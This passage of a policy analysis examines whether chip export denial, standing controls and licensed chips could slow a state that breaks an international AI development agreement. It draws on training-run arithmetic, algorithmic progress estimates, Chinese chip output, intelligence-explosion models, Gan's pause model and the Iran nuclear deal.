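| 0 | 10^27 FLOP | 58 days |
| 1 | 5 × 10^27 FLOP | 290 days |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^28 FLOP | 4 years |
| 3 | 1.25 × 10^29 FLOP | 20 years |

A run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP would take about eight years, and many of the chips would fail before it ended.

The world's chip stock has grown by a factor of three or slightly more a year, which is slower than the growth in compute used for the largest training runs. Companies made up the difference partly by using more of their chips on a single run and running it for longer. A violator could do the same, but only up to a point. If it held 2.4 million H100-equivalents and somehow used them all on a single run, it would gain less than a factor of five in compute, which is less than one year's growth at the frontier.

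The table applies only if someone is training those larger models. If the other states keep to the agreement, no one will be training them, and the violator will stay ahead however slowly it improves. Denial then gives the other states time to negotiate or prepare. If they respond to the breakout by training larger models, their growing chip stocks could let them overtake the violator.

A violator can also build a stronger model without new foreign chips. It can find better training methods, make chips at home, or use the breakout model to speed up its research.

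### Better training methods

If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a run that takes 290 days now would take 96 days a year later and 32 days a year after that. A violator facing a very long run should therefore wait before starting it. If the run would take T years today and efficiency improves by a factor of a each year, a run that starts after w years ends after

w + T ÷ a^w years.

The violator finishes soonest if it waits until the run would take 1 ÷ ln a years, where ln is the natural logarithm. With a threefold gain (a = 3), it would wait about two years, train for 11 months, and finish the eight-year run in just under three years.

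Researchers disagree widely about the yearly gain. The threefold figure comes from a 2024 estimate with a range of 1.5-fold to 64-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts the gain at about sixfold. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho guesses tenfold, with an 80 per cent range of twofold to fiftyfold. He also reports a criticism that the true rate could be up to nine times slower than one of his own papers estimated. The estimates vary so much because researchers infer the gain from released models, and companies often don't publish how much computing power they used.

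The estimates have another weakness when applied to a violator with a fixed stock of chips. They come from years when training runs were growing, and some methods help more in larger runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design that it replaced. For the same result, the transformer needed about a sixth as much computing as the LSTM in runs of 10^15 FLOP, and about a twenty-sixth as much at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Extrapolating to frontier size, they attributed most of the past decade's gains to the transformer and to a better balance between model size and training data. Most of the other methods they tested helped equally at every size but together gave less than a tenfold gain, according to the group's own summary, MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

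*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, works out what this means for fixed computing. On Gundlach and colleagues' figures, efficiency rose about 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, but it would have risen only 155-fold if training runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. It would have grown about 1.9-fold a year, doubling every 13 months instead of every seven. The table shows how much the rate matters to a violator with 500,000 H100-equivalents.

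| Yearly efficiency gain | 290-day run, if it starts a year later | Shortest time to finish the eight-year run |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25-fold (restricted research) | 231 days | 7 years |
| 1.9-fold (runs stay the same size) | 153 days | 4.1 years |
| 3-fold | 96 days | 2.9 years |
| 6-fold | 48 days | 2 years |
| 10-fold | 29 days | 1.7 years |

The 1.9-fold rate may be wrong for a violator. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiment above 10^18 FLOP and extrapolated from there by five orders of magnitude. A violator with 500,000 chips could do training runs a billion times larger than those experiments, and nobody knows how many useful methods remain to be found at that scale. The experiments also didn't test better training data or reinforcement learning. Ho thinks better data is the more likely reason that models improved over the year to early 2026 even though training runs grew little. If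 so, a state with a fixed stock of chips could improve its models in the same way.

Chatham House argues that Chinese companies already get around similar chip shortages. It cites DeepSeek, which it says relied on better memory management and synthetic data instead of the most advanced chips. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* also uses DeepSeek's V3 when it examines whether models can improve without more computing power. But DeepSeek was never completely cut off. It trained V3 on Nvidia's H800s and could learn from methods that larger companies had published. A state that broke an AI agreement could also read published research, unless the agreement had stopped that research. If the other signatories enforced the research ban that Scher and colleagues propose, the violator would have to find most improvements itself, using some of its chips for experiments.

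Better methods therefore let a violator complete an otherwise hopeless follow-on run, and denial only delays it. The delay depends mainly on how fast efficiency improves while runs stay the same size. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) similarly concludes that export controls in general could slow AI development meaningfully if new methods need more computing, but may do much less than governments expect if those methods don't. Forethought adds that if most methods need larger runs, a cap on run size would work better than Scher and colleagues assumed, and their ban on research would be less necessary.

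### Chips made at home

Export denial leaves a violator's own factories running, at least at first. China's are the best studied. CNAS expected them to make about 390,000 H100-equivalents in 2026. IFP estimated that a million H200s would be about four times China's output that year, which implies about 250,000 H100-equivalents. These estimates range from about 10 to 16 per cent of the 2.4 million H100-equivalents that China may hold at the end of 2026.

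Chinese customers want more chips than the factories can make. Huawei expected about $12 billion of revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, and the price of its 950PR reportedly rose by about a fifth, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. Huawei admitted at its annual conference in September that supply could not keep up with demand, according to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026).

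Huawei and its manufacturer, SMIC, plan to expand quickly. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC wants to increase its output of advanced wafers, the silicon discs it cuts into dies, fivefold in two years to 100,000 a month, and to reach half a million by 2030. Huawei has brought forward its next flagship chip to early 2027. It plans a new generation each year until 2029, each with roughly twice the computing power of the last, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. These are company targets, and SMIC still gets far fewer working dies from a wafer than TSMC does. Faster chips may also need more silicon, so doubling the speed of each chip may not double the total computing power a factory produces.

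For training, Chinese chips remain a weaker substitute. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia to run models. Chinese laboratories still rely on Nvidia chips for training, according to The Straits Times. But Z.ai's GLM-5 relies entirely on Chinese chips, according to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026). Huawei claims that its largest systems can link up to a million processors, according to The Indian Express' *China’s Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*. If those links are fast enough, they could partly make up for slower chips.

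Other states could limit this output by withholding memory and chipmaking tools. SK Hynix and Micron supply close to 80 per cent of the world's high-bandwidth memory, and Samsung supplies roughly 20 per cent. Without these suppliers, Chinese factories would depend on stockpiles and Chinese-made memory. Huawei is working on its own memory designs, but building up production takes years. IFP reported in March 2026 that even SK Hynix and Micron did not expect their new memory factories to reach mass production before 2027. Denying tools would mostly prevent expansion, because SMIC could keep using the machines it has. Export controls already cover much of this trade.

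It is very uncertain how much all this would reduce Chinese output over two to five years. The table compares three assumed paths, starting from a stock of 2.4 million H100-equivalents and an output of 390,000 a year. It ignores chip failures and assumes the violator always puts the same share of its stock, about a fifth, into the follow-on run.

| Chinese output after denial | Stock after 2 years | Stock after 5 years | Time for 5 × 10^28 FLOP on the five-year stock |
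|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by half | 2.8 million | 3.4 million | 5.6 years |
| Stays the same | 3.2 million | 4.4 million | 4.4 years |
| Doubles every year | 4.7 million | 27 million | 9 months |

If denial keeps domestic chip output at or below its present level, the new chips help the violator only a little. With output halved, they might not even replace the chips that fail. At a 10% annual failure rate, a stock of 2.4 million chips would lose 240,000 in the first year, while the factories would make 195,000.

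If output doubles every year despite denial, the violator is hardly better off after two years, but after five it could finish the eight-year run in nine months. Denial slows a follow-on run in the next few years on any of these paths. It will still do so after five years only if China fails to replace foreign memory and tools.

The gains from chips and methods multiply. If output stayed the same, the run would take about six years on the stock held two years after the cut-off. A threefold yearly efficiency gain over those two years would cut that to about eight months.

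### Research by the breakout model

The breakout model could also do AI research. Each gain in efficiency would let the same chips run more copies of it, and those copies could look for further gains. If this loop were strong enough, progress would keep speeding up without any new chips or human researchers. Researchers call that a software intelligence explosion, and it is the most serious threat to denial's value against follow-on runs.

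Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, concludes that this could happen only if AI becomes able to do more research tasks and also needs less computing to do them. If only efficiency improves, humans doing the remaining tasks eventually hold up the work. If only the range of tasks grows, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and the total amount of work they can do does not rise.

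Both kinds of progress must also outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Tadepalli measures this with a return for each. For efficiency, the return is the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If it is above one, each round of research brings more than enough progress to offset the added difficulty of the next. He estimates it by dividing the yearly growth rate of efficiency by that of research staff. In logarithmic units, this is 0.92 ÷ 0.86, or 1.07 (95 per cent range 0.45 to 2.52). The return for the range of tasks is 3.45 (0.60 to 8.22).

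Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, with inputs drawn from published ranges, and got an explosion in 49 per cent of them. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too poor to support one. Efficiency had the lower return in 80 per cent of the simulations, and its growth rate largely decided the result. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth rates and in 85 per cent of those with the fastest fifth. His central estimate is so close to one that a small correction would change the answer. It also draws partly on training data from the years when runs were growing, so the true figure for a fixed stock may be lower.

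Tadepalli counts only the chips that run AI researchers, not those needed for experiments and for training the next model. Critics of the explosion argument think those other chips are the real limit on progress. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don’t look good at large scale". If only large experiments can show which ideas work, additional AI researchers sharing the same chips will spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

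In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far research labour can replace computing. Labour replaces computing easily in their baseline model, but hardly at all in a second model that allows for the growing size of frontier experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls these findings inconclusive.

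Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculated whether the loop already sustains itself. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. By their estimate, progress would sustain itself if each extra point on the index raised research effort by at least 15 per cent. Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, and the company's models had gained about 16 points since February 2025, which works out at about 9 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's figure is very likely too high, so the loop is probably weaker still. But they also think the loop is getting stronger, and a breakout model could be a better researcher than any model they considered.

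They also describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if training computing grows with them. Capability would then level off on a fixed stock of chips, however good the research became. They don't claim that the real world is this extreme. Companies may have found methods that need large runs only because they were building larger runs, and researchers with a fixed stock would have reason to look for methods that don't. Ho leans towards thinking that limits on computing would prevent an explosion, but he gives about a 15 per cent chance to a hundred-thousandfold gain in software efficiency within a year of automating AI research.

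A loop that doesn't sustain itself could still help the violator a good deal. If the breakout model doubled the pace of research, a threefold yearly efficiency gain would become ninefold. The violator could then finish the eight-year run in about 21 months instead of nearly three years. It would spend the first 16 of those months waiting for better methods, with all its chips free for research.

A larger stock of chips would make the loop faster. In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (July 2026), Tom Davidson of Forethought uses an AI Futures Project estimate that each tenfold increase in computing speeds up an intelligence explosion about fivefold. He applies it to Plan A, in which the United States and China pause software progress from about 2030 but keep adding chips. Total computing grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the agreement collapsed in 2033,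 the explosion would run 25 times faster than it would have without the extra chips, so a process that would have lasted a year would take two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion would run about 600 times faster, and the same process would take perhaps a single day.

Davidson calls the accumulated chips "dry tinder" and says that unused algorithms would make the danger worse. Under Plan A, companies must publish new algorithms, and an international consortium decides which are too dangerous to use, so a violator could start using the forbidden ones almost immediately.

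By the same rough estimate, a violator with a tenth of the chips would need five times as long to do the same research. If denial froze the violator's chip stock for two years, and the stock would otherwise have tripled each year, its research would then run about 4.6 times slower than on the larger stock. If the stock would otherwise have grown by 45 per cent a year, as estimated for China, research would run only about 1.7 times slower. The fivefold figure is a forecaster's judgement, because nobody has observed such a process.

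If the loop can sustain itself on a fixed stock of chips, denial can slow it but probably won't prevent the follow-on run, especially if the violator starts with a large stock. If the loop needs ever larger experiments, denial can delay the violator for years. The evidence from current models slightly favours the second possibility, but we can infer little from it about a model strong enough to be worth breaking an agreement for.

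Davidson leans towards having states stop building chips and let software improve slowly, which is the opposite of Plan A. He argues that states could always add chips later but would be very reluctant to destroy ones they had already paid for. The main drawback for enforcement is that better methods leak to secret projects more easily than chips do. He is not sure which approach is safer, but under his approach a violator would have far fewer chips when it broke the agreement.

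## What export controls do before a violation

Export denial comes too late to do much about the first forbidden model. Standing export controls act before a violation by leaving a future violator with fewer chips, so its breakout takes longer. The threat of denial can also help beforehand if it persuades a state to keep to the agreement. These two effects can conflict, because a state that receives few foreign chips has little to lose when suppliers cut it off.

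### A smaller stock means a longer breakout

Halving the usable chips doubles the length of a training run, according to the run-time formula. An open violator with a million H100-equivalents could match Grok 4 in 14 days, while one with 500,000 would need 29. If other states need 12 days to notice the breakout and agree on a response, they have two days left to act against the first violator and 17 against the second. Halving the chips may add less response time against a secret violator, because a smaller cluster is harder to find.

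The H200 rule of January 2026 shows roughly how much controls can change. If China had bought all the chips that CNAS calculated it could under the rule, it would have about 3.25 million H100-equivalents at the end of the year instead of 2.4 million. A run on the same share of the stock would then take about a quarter less time. China's stock stayed smaller mainly because Beijing held up the imports.

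Better algorithms gradually cancel this delay. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the compute needed to train a given model halves about every seven and a half months. A state held to half the chips could therefore train the same model just as quickly seven and a half months later. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) defines a policy's "enforcement breaking point" as the amount of training compute at which the policy stops working. Export controls reach that point when a violator can train a dangerous model on chips it smuggled or made at home.

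### How a pause becomes harder to enforce

The time a violator needs also affects whether states can sustain an agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause frontier development for 36 months, with one starting six months behind the other. Before the pause, the follower advances through its own research and through what Gan calls diffusion, or picking up methods from the leader.

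Suppose the leader keeps to the pause and the follower secretly continues. Diffusion closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month, so it contributes less and less as the gap narrows, and the follower has to cover the last stretch mostly through its own research. In a simplified version where that research runs at a constant speed a, the follower draws level after

ln(1 + δG ÷ a) ÷ δ months,

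where G is the gap at the start and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. This is the catch-up time. In the full model it is 12 months at the start of the pause, a figure that Gan took from the AI Futures Project and fitted the model to.

If the leader discovers the violation, it can restart its own programme. It stays ahead only if

detection delay + time to restart < catch-up time.

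The inequality for export denial has the same form, but here the leader responds by resuming development, and nobody withholds chips. If the pause is due to end before the leader can respond, the scheduled restart protects the leader instead.

Both countries keep adding chips during the pause. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research capacity grows with its square root, so research capacity doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating after one year therefore catches up in 8.61 months, and one that starts after two years catches up in 5.74 months, even though the gap between the two countries' models is the same. Detecting the cheating ten months after it starts would be soon enough if the follower began on the first day of the pause, but too late if it began a year in.

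Gan then asks whether both governments would pay for enough monitoring. Each government values mutual restraint at 2.5, a breakout that the other side fails to answer at 3.2, an open race at 1.0, and waiting while the other side advances at 0.6. A violator caught in time ends up in the open race. Cheating stops being worthwhile if the chance of being caught in time is at least

(3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0) = 32 per cent.

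The shorter the catch-up time, the more monitoring it takes to reach 32 per cent. But neither government will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring, because that is all it gains from restraint compared with a race. At Gan's assumed cost of monitoring, the required amount costs exactly 1.5 when the response window is 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. If the leader can restart immediately, catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9, and after that the required monitoring costs each government more than it gains from restraint.

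That date depends heavily on the inputs, which Gan describes as illustrative. If restarting takes two months, cooperation fails at month 10.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, and doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. When Gan replaces the assumed risks of catastrophe with those from the simulated scenario, cooperation works only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

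Two features of the model limit what we can learn from it about export denial. First, nobody in the model can punish a violator after a successful breakout, so export denial plays no part. Second, the follower can overtake the paused leader but not stay ahead. Even if the leader waits the full 36 months, it is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6, because the follower's own research is only about 13 per cent as fast. The critical window therefore matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because the follower could use it before the leader catches up.

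### What a cap on chip growth would change

Catch-up time falls during the pause because computing power grows, so a cap on chips should slow the fall. Gan does not work out this case in detail, but the model's equation for the follower also applies when growth is slower. The table's first row gives Gan's results, and the other rows are new calculations with the same equation and fitted values.

| Growth of computing power | Catch-up time at the start | After one year | After two years | Critical window reached |
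|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every six months | 12 months | 8.6 months | 5.7 months | Month 18.9 |
| Doubles every year | 13.3 months | 11.3 months | 9.4 months | About month 42 |
| 45% a year | 14.1 months | 12.9 months | 11.7 months | About month 81 |
| No growth | 15.1 months | 15.1 months | 15.1 months | Never |

The third row uses the growth estimated for China in 2026 if smuggling continues. The last column keeps Gan's payoffs and cost of monitoring, and assumes that a pause lasts at least until those dates.

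A cap on chips does little at first, but its effect builds up. Gan compares policies by how much they lengthen catch-up time at the start of the pause, and hardware limits look weak on that measure. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds only 1.3 months, while halving diffusion, for example through better security at the leader's laboratories, adds 2.9. But by the table's figures, the same slower growth in chips would more than double how long an agreement could last.

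Export controls alone could not impose such a cap, because they leave the follower's own factories running and don't limit the leader's chips. The leader can cheat too, and its growing stock would shorten the time the follower has to respond. When Gan includes this effect, cooperation can fail as early as month 12.4. The agreement itself would therefore have to cap both countries' stocks, and inspectors would have to check them.

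The relative size of the two chip stocks also matters. Gan considers a follower that relies entirely on its own research. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, a pause is workable only if the leader starts at least 11.6 months ahead. The required lead falls to 7.3 months if the follower has half as much, and to 4.9 months if it has a quarter. Controls that keep a rival's stock small could therefore make a leader with a modest lead more willing to pause.

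*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a member of the team behind the plan, argues against capping chips because new algorithms might leak to secret projects and because more chips would let developers use safer methods that need more computing. To limit the danger from the extra chips if the agreement collapses, the author wants each country to build its new data centres where it could destroy them but not defend them. A co-author estimates about a 50 per cent chance that an international slowdown will break down or seriously degrade within ten years. If that is roughly right, the case for adding chips depends largely on whether the countries would really destroy them.

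### Whether the threat of denial deters

Denial threatens a violator with years of slower follow-on runs and fewer copies of its models. Gan's payoffs give a rough estimate of the loss needed to deter cheating, but not of the loss denial would actually cause. An unanswered breakout is worth 0.7 more than mutual restraint. If every breakout led to denial that lowered the violator's payoff by at least 0.7, neither country would gain by cheating, even without monitoring. If the violator thought there was only an even chance that suppliers would carry out the threat, the loss would have to be 1.4. A guaranteed loss of 0.35 would not deter cheating by itself, but it would shorten the critical window from 6.89 months to about 3.1, so an agreement could last longer on the same monitoring budget.

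The loss needed to deter a violator grows with what it hopes to gain. Doubling the value that Gan assigns to strategic control raises the required loss from 0.7 to 2.1. A government that expects its first forbidden model to be decisive will also give less weight to later losses. It may think it can use the model to force suppliers to lift the ban, or to design and make better chips itself. Denial is more likely to deter a government that wants a somewhat better commercial model, because it still needs foreign customers and rented data centres.

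The threat also depends on what suppliers still provide. A government that blocks chips at its own border, as Beijing did with most of the H200s, is unlikely to fear losing them. It has more reason to fear losing rented computing and the foreign memory and servicing its factories still need.

States without a chip industry have more to lose from export denial. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which only countries that follow an international agency's safeguards could import the most advanced chips. Belfield argues that this would be easier to enforce than limits on nuclear goods, because many steps in making AI chips each depend on one to three companies. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members restrict nuclear exports, deals with six to 59 manufacturers for each type of equipment. But Belfield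 expects these institutions to take years or decades to build.

A ban is easier to organise when there are few suppliers, but each supplier then loses more. *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025), from ITIF, a technology-policy think tank in Washington, reports that Nvidia took a $5.5 billion hit when the United States restricted exports of its H20 chip. Companies facing losses that large would press their governments to keep the ban short.

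Washington's record gives a violator further reason to doubt the threat. As Chatham House recounts, President Trump scrapped his predecessor's worldwide limits on chip sales in May 2025 and later allowed H200 sales with a 25 per cent tariff, while Congress pushed for tighter controls. The US rule on Chinese subsidiaries lasted only six weeks. Allied suppliers have also been slow to act. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* notes that loopholes in US controls allowed Tokyo Electron of Japan and ASML of the Netherlands to keep servicing machines that SMIC relies on to make advanced chips. A government planning a breakout could reasonably bet that at least one supplier would return before the ban did serious damage.

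### Iran's uranium

Iran is the closest precedent for a state that already holds what it needs for a breakout. Its breakout time depends on its centrifuges, which enrich uranium, and on how much enriched uranium it already has. The 2015 deal required Iran to cut its enriched uranium by 98 per cent, and its breakout time rose from two or three months to at least a year, according to the White House's *JCPOA What You Need to Know*.

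The Iran nuclear deal (JCPOA) limited Iran to a stock of 300 kilograms of uranium enriched to no more than 3.67 per cent. That was about a quarter of what Iran would need to make one weapon by enriching it further, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the JCPOA*. Iran also had to sell the excess, ship it abroad or dilute it, and put more than 13,000 centrifuges into monitored storage, according to the association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) at a Glance*.

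The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later exceeded its limits. Iran's breakout time had fallen to three or four months by December 2020, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2021), and to a week or less by November 2024, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Just before Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran held 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium, about 33 times the old cap. Of this, 440.9 kilograms was enriched to as much as 60 per cent, enough for several weapons if enriched further, according to PBS's *What to know about the UN reimposing snapback sanctions*.

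The negotiators of the 2015 Iran deal also tried to make the threat of sanctions credible. Once a party to the deal reported a violation, the earlier UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to extend the relief. A permanent member therefore could not veto their return, as JURIST's *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty* explains. France, Germany and the United Kingdom used this "snapback" in August 2025, and the sanctions returned on 28 September. They included an arms embargo, asset freezes, a ban on enrichment and limits on trade in nuclear and missile goods, according to Nichols's *UN Arms Embargo, Other Sanctions Reimposed on Iran Over Nuclear Programme* (2025).

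The threat of sanctions did not get Iran to readmit inspectors to its nuclear sites or account for its highly enriched uranium, according to a European statement quoted by CBS News. The sanctions have not removed the stock either. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026) reported that in November 2026, after more than a year of sanctions and a second round of military strikes, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) still could not verify the location or condition of the 440.9 kilograms. This is an imperfect test of sanctions, because Iran had already shut inspectors out after the first strikes. But the uranium that did leave Iran's stock left under the 2015 deal, in return for relief from sanctions.

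An AI agreement could copy the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran, so that chip exports stopped automatically unless the parties voted to continue them. The snapback's 30-day delay would have to be much shorter, since 500,000 H100-equivalents could match the computation used to train Grok 4 in that time. An automatic rule also wouldn't guarantee that every state obeyed it. Russia disputed the legitimacy of the returning sanctions, according to Iran Watch (2025), and China had remained a major buyer of Iranian oil.

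The Iran deal's limits were due to expire in stages. Even if Iran had complied fully, its breakout time would have dropped to about ten weeks in year 13 and to less than three weeks by year 16, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?*. As in Gan's model, permitted growth in capacity would have shortened the warning time.

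The comparison with uranium fails in several ways, most of which make chips the harder case. The computing needed to train a given model falls each year, while the uranium needed for a bomb stays roughly constant. A nuclear violator must still build a weapon after it has the material, but an AI violator can use its model as soon as training ends. Chips are also much more useful in peacetime than highly enriched uranium. Cutting China's chips by 98 per cent would leave it with 48,000 H100-equivalents, enough to train a model matching Grok 4 in about ten months. That is close to the one-year breakout time the Iran deal aimed for, but a government that accepted such a cut would have to give up most of its AI industry.

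In another respect, export denial suits chips better than enriched uranium, because chips wear out. A long embargo can shrink a state's chip stock by keeping it from replacing chips that fail. Sanctions could not do the same to Iran's enriched uranium, which lasts for a very long time and was already enough for several bombs.

The political position would also differ from Iran's. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) distinguishes the IAEA's checks on whether a country's civilian nuclear programme is really civilian from arms control, in which states verify limits they have agreed with each other. An AI agreement between the United States and China would mostly be arms control, and either country could retaliate against sanctions in ways that Iran could not.

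### How standing controls can weaken later leverage

Standing controls may lead a state to build a chip industry that makes later denial ineffective. ITIF argues that this is happening in China. In 2019, TSMC made Huawei's Ascend 910 chip in Taiwan. After US restrictions, Huawei moved production to mainland China, and by 2022 it was making a slightly better version there. ITIF also points to the 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) chip investment fund that China set up in 2024.

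The fund is limited evidence that export controls pushed China to build its own chip industry. ITIF reports that China made similar investments in 2014 and 2019, before the United States restricted AI chips in 2022, so it already wanted its own industry. The controls probably did help that industry by giving Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. ITIF supports controls on chipmaking machines, which slow the growth of a domestic industry without creating a protected market for its chips in the same way.

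A state may also refuse an agreement that would lock in its disadvantage. Gan's model includes a version of this problem. In its main example, each country would gain half the control in an open race, and cooperation fails at month 18.9. If the leader expects 55 per cent, cooperation fails at month 10.8, and at 60 per cent it fails at month 2.9. The weaker follower gains less from restraint, so it is more tempted to cheat. Standing controls could therefore give the leader more time to respond but make the follower less willing to cooperate.

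That result assumes that the agreement gives each country the share of control it would have won in a race. Supporters of export controls argue that a state losing the race has the most reason to accept a pause. They would be right if the agreement offered that state something better than its position in the race, such as a larger say over how both countries use AI.

Suppliers could also offer to relax the controls if a state signs the agreement, much as Iran received sanctions relief. But relaxing the controls would increase the stock of chips that the agreement is meant to limit, whereas sanctions relief did not return Iran's uranium.

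Selling chips so that there is something to withhold later has the same drawback. Suppose suppliers sold China 900,000 H100-equivalents a year for two years, on top of the 2.4 million it may hold at the end of 2026. They could then threaten to withhold the next 900,000, but China would already have 1.8 million more chips, and a run using the same share of its chips would take 43 per cent less time. Renting out chips located abroad avoids this, because the violator loses access as soon as the operator cuts it off. Selling chips would be less risky if suppliers could switch them off after delivery.

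## Arrangements for cutting off chips already installed

As far as outsiders know, no supplier can switch off AI chips it has already sold. To gain that ability, states would have to modify the chips, or the facilities that house them, before a breakout begins. Several proposals would do this, and some could cut denial lag from months or years to days. But most cover only chips made after the states agree, and a violator could do its first run on older ones.

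### Usage licences

A usage licence is a signed, expiring permission that a chip needs to run at full speed. The issuer signs each licence with a private key, which is a long secret number. The chip contains a matching public key, which lets it check a signature but not forge one. Each licence is valid for one chip and sets a limit, such as 30 days or a certain number of operations. The chip counts down to the limit, then slows or stops until it gets a new licence. An operator could bring in licences on a memory stick, so the chips need no internet connection.

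If a state breaks the agreement, the issuer stops signing. Nobody has to find the chips, and the last one stops within one licence period. Suppose the expiry dates fall evenly across a period of P days. The violator then loses its chips at a steady rate, and before the last one stops it gets as much computing as its full stock would supply in P ÷ 2 days. The run fails if

detection delay + decision time + P ÷ 2 < run time on the full stock.

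The table assumes that other states take 12 days to notice the breakout and agree on a response.

| Training run | Time on the full stock | Licence period must be shorter than |
|---|---|---|
| Match Grok 4 with 1 million chips | 14 days | 4 days |
| Match Grok 4 with 500,000 chips | 29 days | 34 days |
| Match Grok 4 with 300,000 chips | 48 days | 72 days |
| Match Astra with 1 million chips | 4 to 6 weeks | 32 to 60 days |

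With 90-day licences, a violator with 500,000 chips would finish its training run on day 31 instead of day 29. If all the chips renewed 30-day licences on the same day, a violator that started just afterwards would have nearly 30 days on its full stock, enough to finish that run. With staggered expiry dates, it would get the equivalent of 27 days on its full stock and fall just short. These figures assume that the violator can keep training efficiently as its chips stop working, which would be difficult.

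Very short licences are risky in normal times. If banks and hospitals depended on chips with four-day licences, a fault at the issuer could stop their AI services within the week.

Withholding licences would also prevent a finished model from running on any chip that needs a licence to operate, but a small team would need only a few chips without that requirement to use the model for cyber attacks or weapons research.

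### How far the technology has come

Neither Nvidia nor any other large chipmaker has announced an AI chip that needs an expiring licence, and the millions of chips already in use lack the feature. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois who designed chips when he was a physicist, told Reuters in 2025 that he wanted regulators to keep unlicensed chips from starting up. He went on to co-sponsor the Chip Security Act, which deals only with where chips are. In November 2026 he said he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year, under which advanced chips would need a licence to operate and would have to verify it before connecting, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). If a chip checked its licence only when it connected or started, a violator could leave it running, so the chip would have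 to repeat the check for withholding a licence to have any effect.

States might be able to add licences to old chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip. It could save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips it exchanges data with, and its enclosure could destroy the chip if it detected tampering. Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. That time has passed, but the chips in American and Chinese data centres still have no such processor.

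Fitting it would take a long time even if it were ready. China's chips amount to 2.4 million H100-equivalents, but the number of physical chips is much higher because its 1.5 million H20s count as only about 220,000. If China had 4 million chips in servers of eight, a thousand teams that each converted two servers a day would need 250 days. China would have to give the teams access the whole time, and it could stop cooperating at any point.

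If only new chips carried licences, the chips already installed would remain a threat for years. If China bought 900,000 licensed H100-equivalents on top of the 2.4 million unlicensed ones it may have at the end of 2026, other states could switch off only 27 per cent of its computing power. By ChinaTalk's figures, Chinese manufacturers made about half of the chips in the country at the end of 2025, and an American export rule could not put licences on those. An agreement would have to oblige Huawei to build licensing into its chips, and someone outside China would have to hold the key.

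The mechanism could also fail. A state can study the chips it owns for years, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that the security features of existing chips would hold against a well-resourced government. If a violator with a million licensed chips bypassed the licences on a tenth of them, it would have 100,000 working chips, enough to match Grok 4 in 145 days. Other states might learn of this only when chips without valid licences kept running.

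### Nvidia's and China's objections

China objected to remote control of its chips before anyone had built it. In July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20 chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips and American experts' claims that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology was mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in August that the chips had no kill switches and should not have any, because hackers and hostile states could exploit a built-in way to disable them.

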